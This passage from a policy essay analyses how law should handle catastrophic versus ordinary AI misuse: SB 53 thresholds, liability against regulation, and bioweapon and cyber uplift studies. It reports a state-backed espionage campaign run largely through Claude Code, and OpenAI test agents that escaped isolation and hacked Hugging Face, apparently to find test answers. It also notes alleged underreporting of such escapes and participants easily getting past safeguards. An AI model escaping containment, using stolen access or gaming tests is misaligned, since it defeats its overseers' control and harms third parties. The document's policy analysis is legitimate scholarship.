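The dollar threshold is no easier to apply. A 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year. Most of this was response costs and the rest was lost business, so it is unclear how much a court would count as property damage. Even $3 billion in clear property damage would not meet SB 53's definition if the attack had meaningful human oversight. A gang that picks the hospitals, sets the ransom and negotiates with the victims is probably exercising such oversight, no matter how much of the code a model wrote.

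In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of its targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

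The people made the most important decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in and which data to take. It would be hard to call this an attack without meaningful human intervention, even though a human did only a tenth or a fifth of the work. A group that skipped those approvals and let Claude run would come closer to SB 53's definition, but it might well do less damage, given how often Claude was wrong. The European Code of Practice does not require that an attack lack meaningful human intervention, and this campaign comes much closer to meeting its test, which is whether a model significantly helps people attack on a large scale.

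The harm is also hard to value in dollars. There were no known deaths, and Anthropic reported no loss near $1 billion. A stolen chemical process might be worth a great deal to a competitor even though its owner can keep using it, and a stolen government document may have no market price. American law on hacking and economic espionage covers the conduct, but charging foreign agents is much easier than arresting them.

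Prosecutors have charged the suspect in the Florida State University shooting with killing two people and injuring six. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT gave the suspect specific advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the evidence includes more than 200 AI messages. It also mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over a February 2026 attack in British Columbia that killed eight people.

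Uthmeier is investigating whether OpenAI itself is criminally responsible. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that a person in ChatGPT's position would face murder charges. But aiding a crime normally requires an intention to help, and it is unclear whose intention would count when the advice came from software. Negligence claims like Joshi's don't require that intention.

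OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, according to the American law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That defence resembles SB 53's exclusion for public information, but the shooting would fall outside the law's definition even without the exclusion. It killed too few people, a gun is not a CBRN weapon, and a person rather than the model carried out the attack. The last two reasons would also apply to a much deadlier attack. In 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry through a crowd. If he had planned it with a chatbot, the deaths would have been well over California's threshold, but the chatbot's help would still not have matched any kind of conduct the law lists.

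**Hugging Face.** The fifth case is not misuse, because no person intended the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models were running as agents, which can act with little human direction, and they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part and that the intrusion lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers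 to a cybersecurity test.

The break-in matches the conduct in SB 53's definition more closely than any of the other cases, because it was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control. Its scale fell far short of the definition. But a developer must also consider what could have happened, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure at risk. If agents with the same abilities had entered a hospital network or a power company, the damage might have gone far beyond five datasets, though the actual outcome is little evidence of how likely that was.

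Computer-crime law is hard to apply here because it generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit organisation, has nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute. According to the National Law Review, it argues that developers cannot escape responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit.

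Bonta took a different approach when he sued on 16 November 2026. He claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. He doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face. Part of his case concerns what the company told the public. According to Xinhua, he alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests, although the public had heard of only 27.

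Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and OpenAI describing the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". Both descriptions could be true, because a company can carelessly allow a foreseeable attack without directing it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may count against calling OpenAI unusually careless, but if the whole industry knew of the problem, it is harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

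### Adding up harm and judging it in advance

The fraud case shows a weakness in a single-incident test. A developer could correctly conclude that its model creates no catastrophic risk of fraud even while the model helps criminals take more than $1 billion a year. SB 53 gives the developer no reason to add up those losses. That may suit a law aimed at sudden disasters, but the losses may still be large, and police and banks may not be coping with them.

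Consumer law can add up penalties across many violations, even if the harm doesn't all come from one event. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400,000 violations would cost one defendant $1 billion. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations, and the money would go to the state rather than to the people who lost money.

Developers also often cannot tell, when they receive a request, how severe the harm will be. The spies in Anthropic's case claimed to work for a security firm and broke the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Sometimes the facts remain unclear long afterwards. James Gates is suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to the Hindustan Times. A developer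 reading such a conversation as it happened would have had less evidence than the prosecutors, and would have had to guess whether it concerned a novel, a murder or something larger.

A cyberattack can grow larger than even the attackers expect. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious code disguised as ransomware, through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. Both petty extortionists and hostile states could use code that spreads by itself. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) calls AI models a powerful dual-use cybersecurity tool because they are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A safeguard that restricts this ability restricts it for everyone, so a rule written for catastrophic cyberattacks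 will also affect petty hackers and defenders.

This overlap is much smaller in biology. Few ordinary crimes involve growing a virus, so a developer that blocks detailed help with dangerous pathogens will interfere mostly with scientists. A separate category for catastrophic misuse is therefore easier to apply to biological weapons than to hacking, where the same request may lead to a $500 theft or a $5 billion blackout.

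### Whether an arbitrary line is a bad one

Critics can fairly say that the line between ordinary and catastrophic misuse is arbitrary. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets SB 53's casualty threshold, but one that kills 49 does not, which is hard to defend on moral grounds. A company that expects $990 million in damage also has almost the same reason to take care as one that expects $1.01 billion.

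The usual reply is that law needs workable cut-offs. California generally treats a theft of more than $950 as grand theft, although stealing slightly more than that is no worse morally than stealing slightly less. A rule against "very serious" harm would leave each developer to decide what that meant, and a court might disagree years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan strongly criticise the use of training compute to decide which models to regulate. They accept proxies in general, noting that the law relies on them constantly, but object to using one that is a poor guide to danger.

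The numerical thresholds meet that standard better than the list of conduct does. Fifty casualties is a crude measure of scale, but a worse attack is at least more likely to exceed it. The list of conduct uses human oversight to decide which cyberattacks count, and oversight is a poor guide to how bad an attack will be. The ransomware gang and the spies would probably escape the definition even if they had done a hundred times the damage, so the need for a cut-off doesn't justify basing it on oversight.

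A badly placed line also matters less when other law applies on both sides of it. The ransomware gang would face prison whether or not its attack counted as catastrophic. If it didn't count, the developer would have no duty to prepare for such attacks, but a legislature can create that duty without calling every serious harm a catastrophe, as the EU did for nudification.

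## Why punishment and damages after the fact may be too weak for catastrophic misuse

A society can control a danger by making people pay for the harm they cause or by regulating them beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that decide which works better. Regulation has the advantage when the authorities know more about a risk than the people creating it, when those people could not pay for the harm, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit. The fourth factor is the cost of running each system. Shavell was writing about accidents, so in a case of misuse his theory applies most naturally to the developer, whose carelessness may let someone else do harm on purpose.

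| Factor | Romance scams | A biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Developers know more than regulators | Developers know the model, but governments may know more about weapons |
| Ability to pay | A large developer could pay | No developer could pay for the worst attacks |
| Chance of escaping a suit | High, because victims rarely know which model a scammer used | Uncertain, because investigators might never trace the help to a model |
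| Running costs | Suits over small losses can cost more than they recover | Regulators would have few developers to supervise, but would have to do it every year |

Catastrophic and ordinary misuse differ most in the developer's ability to pay damages. In both cases, the chance that the developer will escape a suit is a reason to regulate, so Shavell's factors can justify prevention for ordinary misuse too. His *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally works best.

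People who want special preventive rules for catastrophic misuse argue roughly as follows:

1. Punishment and damages work by deterring wrongdoers and compensating victims.
2. Punishment does not deter some attackers, and no payment can make up for mass death.
3. A developer could not pay for a catastrophe, so it takes too little care to prevent one.
4. Law and industry usually learn from failures, but here one failure would be too many.
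5. Preventive rules can be narrow enough to be worth their cost.

Premise 2 is about the user and premise 3 is about the developer, so someone who accepted only premise 2 might want quite different rules from someone who accepted only premise 3.

### Premise 1: deterrence and compensation

Criminal law can also punish people before they cause harm. Under American federal law, anyone who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, and so can anyone who attempts or conspires to do so. A lesser offence covers possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, even if prosecutors can't prove a plan to attack. A would-be bioterrorist has therefore committed a crime by the time he starts growing the culture, and police can arrest him before he hurts anyone. Critics of new AI laws can therefore say that weapons offences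 already exist to deal with him.

That is right about the user, provided the police find him in time. But these offences require knowledge or intent, so they don't cover a developer whose carelessness let its model help him. General law has also had gaps that legislators noticed only after a scare. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with white-supremacist ties, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post. Owning the bacteria was legal at the time. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud, an offence that also covers romance scams, and in 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens.

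### Premise 2: attackers who do not fear prison

In March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Japan had the death penalty and eventually hanged the sect's leader and twelve followers, but the threat of execution had not deterred them. In the United States, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

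Ordinary crime also has offenders whom punishment does not deter. Many school shooters expect to die, yet nobody concludes that murder law is useless. Even fanatics tend to depend on people who do fear prison. Aum needed chemists and suppliers, any of whom might have refused or gone to the police. An AI model weakens this check only if it can replace these accomplices, and how far models can do that is an empirical question. To distinguish catastrophic misuse from ordinary misuse, the argument therefore needs to establish both that some attackers are undeterred and that one of them could kill thousands with a model's help.

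Damages can't bring back even a single murder victim, but a solvent defendant can at least support the victim's dependants. After a very large attack, there might be no solvent defendant, and the government would have to pay. After September 11, Congress created a fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. The average award for a death was about $2 million, so a million deaths at the same rate would cost about $2 trillion.

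In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers this kind of no-fault compensation for harm caused by AI agents. A no-fault fund pays victims quickly because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. But it gives developers no reason to be more careful unless they pay into it in proportion to the risks they create.

### Premise 3: a developer that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like a liability of $30,000, since he loses everything either way. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

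Suppose an AI developer is worth $50 billion, and releasing its new model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion in harm. A $200 million precaution would remove the risk. The firm cares only about money and would certainly lose in court. The expected harm to society is $1 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the most the firm can lose is $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. Buying the precaution would leave the firm $150 million worse off on average, so it would choose not to buy it.

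Damages give the firm too little reason to act only when the risk is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 250. Above that range, the firm's own expected loss exceeds the precaution's $200 million cost, so it buys the precaution without any regulation. Below that range, the expected harm to everyone is less than $200 million, so the precaution isn't worth its cost to society either.

Shavell's model extends this to precautions of any size. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of disaster at that level of spending, L the harm and A the firm's assets. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm that is liable for whatever harm it causes, but cares only about its average profit, minimises x + p(x)A because it can pay at most A. If L is $1 trillion, an extra dollar of care is worthwhile for society if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least one in a trillion. A firm with $50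 billion in assets stops spending once an extra dollar cuts that chance by less than one in 50 billion.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, than under strict liability, where it pays regardless. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $40 million and halves the risk, and a court would regard any firm taking it as careful. Under strict liability, the firm wouldn't buy it, because it saves only $25 million in expected damages. Under negligence, the firm would buy it, because a careful firm owes nothing and so saves the full $50 million. The precaution is also worthwhile for society, since it prevents $500 million in expected harm. The firm still wouldn't buy the $200 million precaution under either rule.

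The problem is smaller for AI developers worth much more than $50 billion. In the example, a firm worth over $200 billion would buy the precaution, and Google's parent company is worth trillions. But the harm could also be larger than in the example. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $13 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules, so a million deaths would count as $13 trillion. A company's market value before a disaster also overstates what its victims could collect afterwards, because much of that value consists of expected profits that would vanish.

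Managers also have reasons to be careful that don't depend on the company's assets, such as conscience and fear of prison. Reputation adds less than one might think, because a company can't lose more than its whole value, whether to damages or to departing customers.

One objection is that a firm facing bankruptcy may take too much care, and *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes conditions under which this can happen. One reason is that victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety, so the owners bear only part of the cost of that spending. This effect matters when disaster is likely, but at odds of 1 in 1,000 it is tiny, because each dollar of care still costs the owners about 99.9 cents.

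### When a developer is liable for a user's crime

The worked example assumed that courts would make the developer pay. Tort law, the civil law on wrongful injury, applies to developers by default, and Dean Ball points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that no law exempts software from it. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) analyses what this means for developers when other people use their models to cause harm. The main obstacle for victims is again that courts often hold only the criminal responsible for an unforeseeable crime. Courts are much less willing to do so when the defendant's carelessness lay in failing to guard against that very crime, as when a hotel fits no locks on its guests' doors.

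Lawsuits over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing show how differently liability for an attack can turn out for two defendants. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued companies whose fertiliser had allegedly gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies in 1999, treating the bombers' conduct as an intervening cause that the companies had no duty to guard against. But victims also sued the Port Authority, which had been warned in 1985 that someone could drive a car bomb into its underground garage. In 2005 a jury put 68 percent of the fault on the Port Authority and 32 percent on the terrorists. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private AI company wouldn't have.

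In 2003, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and Boeing over the September 11 attacks. He thought the airlines could reasonably have foreseen that a hijacked plane might crash, even if nobody had predicted this particular attack.

A frontier developer that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons and publishes the results would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable, so its position is more like the garage owner's than the fertiliser companies'. The victims would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have had better safeguards, and that the attack would have failed or done less damage without the model's help. The second point could be very hard to prove if the attacker also used textbooks and other models.

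Abungu (2026), writing about harm by AI agents, wants courts to use clear categories that favour the injured when deciding whether a developer owes a duty of care. Courts would leave detailed arguments about what was foreseeable until they consider breach and causation. This would probably bring more cases to trial, but their outcomes would still be uncertain, which further weakens the developer's incentive. If the firm in the example had only a one-in-five chance of losing in court, its expected loss would fall from $50 million to $10 million.

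### Charging developers for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the largest harms. He writes in Noema that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care whether the damage grows. But he wants to keep liability central and strengthen it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when a smaller harm reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts make developers pay for the catastrophe they risked.

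His example is an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into a dangerous drug trial. Each suffers $100,000 in harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court adds that sum as punitive damages, or $20 million per person. The system in this example acted against its deployer's wishes, but a court could treat misuse the same way, for example if a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen and, through a mistake, killed three people instead of three million.

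American law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages on this scale. They normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to change that requirement. In his example, the punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Because that limit comes from the Constitution, a legislature can't repeal it.

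The award would also have to be much larger if near misses were rare. Suppose a developer creates the same $2 billion expected harm but has only a 10 percent chance of facing a near-miss suit. A $2 billion award then costs it only $200 million on average. Full deterrence would require a $20 billion award, and at lower probabilities the required award would exceed what the company could pay, which was the original problem. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method fails for catastrophes unlikely to give a warning first, and biological attacks may well be among these.

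Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it bought enough cover or raised enough capital to insure itself. He calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation, and in effect it makes the insurer the regulator.

Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can see how careful they are. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) repeats this warning from his earlier work. If insurers can't observe care, insurance makes companies less careful, because they no longer have even their own assets at stake. An insurer could check whether an AI developer had installed a filter, but would find it harder to tell whether staff were reading the alerts.

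Insurance also can't fully cover the worst cases. If the example's 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss recurred every year, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. But the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Nuclear power has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to buy insurance and caps their liability, leaving the public to bear the rest. Weil opposes copying the Act for AI because the cap would remove developers' incentive to worry about the largest harms.

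### Premise 4: one failure is too many

Courts define reasonable care by judging failures. This is slow but tolerable when the failures are small and frequent, as with road accidents, but the first case of catastrophic misuse might come after thousands of deaths. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent certification of AI companies, complains that judges and juries without technical expertise set the standard only after someone has been hurt. By then the technology may have changed so much that the ruling is little use.

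Smaller events can warn of a catastrophe, but only if someone recognises them. Two such events preceded Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, and neither prevented it. In 1993 the sect sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. It used a harmless vaccine strain, so neighbours noticed only a foul smell, and the authorities did not understand what had happened until years later. In 1994 the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing several people. Police first suspected a local man whose own wife was among the victims, and the sect was free to attack the subway nine months later.

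Developers and governments can also learn from tests, simulations and other industries. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should use such evidence as well as observed harm. That is a partial answer to critics who call catastrophic misuse speculative, but Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are.

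The critics' best objection is that nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack well enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000, where the $200 million precaution is worthwhile, from 1 in 100,000, where it isn't. Weil points out that any programme to reduce AI risk, whether it relies on regulation, subsidies or lawsuits, depends at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk, but this doesn't show that the estimate should be high. A better response to the uncertainty is to favour cheap precautions. One that cost $5 million and removed the same risk would be worthwhile at odds as low as 1 in 200,000.

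Liability may even discourage developers from finding out how likely catastrophic misuse is. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of civil liability for AI developers, but warns that the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose new dangers. An internal test showing that a model can help with a pathogen could become the plaintiff's strongest evidence. Because society relies heavily on developers to discover these dangers, Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts must check that developers are looking for them.

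### Premise 5: rules narrow enough to be worth having

Weil doubts that regulators can write good rules for a technology they understand less well than the companies do. He argues that regulators can require established safety practices, but that a developer expecting to pay for harm would adopt most of those anyway and also look for new ones. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, take the opposite view and treat tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

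Weil's objection is strongest against rules that specify technical safeguards. It is weaker against a duty to test for a short list of dangers and let an outsider check the results, because the regulator then doesn't need to know the best safeguard. Such a duty would also affect few companies and ordinary users. Rules that lead developers to block scientific requests are more burdensome, and whether they are justified depends on how much legitimate work they stop.

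Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that rules about the use of AI are not enough for frontier models, since only the developer can carry out tasks such as testing a model before release. He also distrusts a central regulator, and proposes instead that the government license competing private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would be safe from tort suits over misuse by its customers. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and victims could still sue if its own model escaped its control.

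Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims generally can't sue for carrying a criminal's calls. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue on economic grounds that unpredictable courts discourage useful activity, and that firms that comply with safety standards should therefore sometimes be exempt from liability altogether.

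California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. The original version would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage. Such bills differ from the law Congress passed in 2005 to protect gun makers, which blocks most suits over crimes committed with guns without requiring a certified level of care.

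In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the general approach but doubts that it would work when it mattered most. A developer that believed its next system would transform the world might not care about lawsuits, and so might not join. Governments might exempt models they considered important to national security. The plan also depends on the threat of harsh and erratic lawsuits to persuade developers to join, so lawmakers would have a reason not to improve liability law for everyone else.

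The worked example suggests that the exchange makes more sense for catastrophic misuse than for ordinary misuse. Protecting the $50 billion firm from suits over a catastrophe removes an incentive worth only $50 million, which was too weak anyway. If a good auditor then insists on the $200 million precaution, society is better off. For harm that the firm could pay for in full, the shield removes an incentive that works. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the shield to harms below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. That would restore liability for catastrophes, where it deters least, although it would let victims claim the company's assets. It would not help with near misses, because most would fall below the limit and the shield would block the punitive damages that Weil wants.

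### Precedents from dangerous materials

Governments already restrict some materials before anyone misuses them. American laboratories must register to hold certain pathogens and toxins, the FBI checks their staff, and inspectors visit. These rules would have stopped Harris, who had no good reason to own plague bacteria. They are less effective against someone like Ivins, who worked with anthrax as part of his job.

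Explosives are much easier to license when few people need them. American buyers of dynamite must have a federal licence or permit. Ammonium nitrate is harder to license because farmers buy it by the tonne as fertiliser. Timothy McVeigh used it in the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people in 1995. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate its sale. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not completed them more than a decade later. A general-purpose AI model has far more legitimate users than ammonium nitrate.

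Controls on drug ingredients have had large effects that didn't last. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that when American authorities shut down two major suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995, the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their earlier levels within eighteen. A delay of several months achieves little against a steady drug trade, but it could be valuable against catastrophic misuse if vaccine makers or software companies used the time to prepare. These controls also show that governments sometimes regulate suppliers to prevent harm far below catastrophic scale.

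Nuclear material is the most successful case of control and probably the least like software. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough measure of what a bomb requires. Producing that much takes a specialised plant, and inspectors can weigh the output. Controlling nuclear information has been much harder. In 1979 the American government won a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

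A model's weights are information too, and anyone who has them can easily copy them. But while they stay on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor customers and cut them off, which a fertiliser seller can't do after a sale. So the precedents from physical materials apply fairly well to hosted models, where control may even be somewhat stronger, and badly to weights that have already spread. They may apply best to the physical things an attacker still needs after getting a model's advice.

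*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on industries where the product matters more than the raw material, including aviation, in which third parties rigorously check manufacturers' safety work. This seems closer to frontier AI because there are few companies to check, their products are complicated, and the checker doesn't have to track every customer.

### Catastrophe and present harms

Some critics accept that the danger is real but think it gets too much attention. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. A prosecutor who spends a year on a hypothetical pathogen can't spend that year on scams or fake nudes, which have victims now.

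There is only weak evidence that concern about catastrophic misuse crowds out concern about ordinary misuse, or the reverse. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about those risks, but not less worried about immediate harms. Legislatures have also addressed both. California enacted safety rules for companion chatbots within weeks of SB 53, and the EU banned nudification apps after regulating frontier models.

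Public concern doesn't guarantee money or staff, and a small enforcement agency may have to choose between policing catastrophic misuse and ordinary misuse. Congress would make that trade-off explicit if it passed a law on catastrophic misuse that also overrode state laws on fraud, chatbots or deepfakes. Victims of ordinary misuse would then lose some protection for the sake of preventing a disaster that might never happen.

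## Evidence on how much AI models help people cause mass harm

The case for special preventive rules assumes that a model could bring about a mass attack that would otherwise have failed or never been tried. Researchers test this differently in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields that worry governments most. In biology, they usually give people harmless or written versions of dangerous work and see whether a model helps, while in cybersecurity they usually let the model attack a simulated network on its own. The biology results are mixed, and the cybersecurity results have changed greatly since April 2026.

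### What a study has to compare

Uplift is the difference a model makes to how well a person does a harmful task. Let p₁ be the chance that people of a given skill level succeed with a model, and p₀ the chance that equally skilled people succeed with other ordinary resources, including internet search. The uplift is p₁ − p₀, though many studies report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead. The ratio alone can mislead because it is 2 whether a model raises the chance of success from 20 to 40 percent or from one in a million to two in a million.

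Marginal risk is about harm rather than performance. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that each succeeds (p) and the harm from each success (h), then subtract the same product for a world without AI:

marginal risk = N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀

An uplift study estimates only p₁ and p₀. It can't show how many more people would try to make a weapon because a model made it look feasible, or whether their attacks would be larger.

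For the comparison to be fair, the two groups should differ only in their access to a model. Researchers can assign people at random, or have the same people do some tasks with a model and others without. Both groups need equal time, and the internet group must not get AI help through search summaries. The participants' skill also matters, because a model that saves an expert a week of work may be useless to someone with no lab experience. Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. With the safeguards off, a study measures how much the model could help someone who had bypassed them, which may be far more than it would help an ordinary customer.

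The choice of baseline can make a risk look negligible. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success with internet search and a 3 percent chance with any one of three rival models. Each model adds two percentage points compared with search but almost nothing compared with the other two, so all three developers could call their marginal risk negligible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. SB 53 avoids this problem because it does not count another foundation model as a public source.

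### Biology on paper

Models do very well on written biology tests. In 2025, a leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers difficult practical problems in the laboratory, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. But this result doesn't show what a person could do with the model's answers.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues came closer to measuring uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They gave biology novices eight sets of written and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each in one of the two conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those using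 only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores, although the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Some participants evidently ignored good answers or asked poor questions, so more practice might have raised their scores. Safeguards didn't hinder participants much. Almost 90 percent reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

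Developers run similar trials before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and tests, describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave meaningful help to people with basic technical training, and released it under stricter safeguards. Such trials have been very small, however. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with only 8 to 10 participants, where one unusually able person could noticeably shift the average.

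### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

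The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to show that the models didn't help, though the result is often read that way. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with model access cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to complete the tasks. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

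Some of the other results favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the model group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Overall, the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect on novices in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a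 modest one.

### Why the two kinds of result diverge

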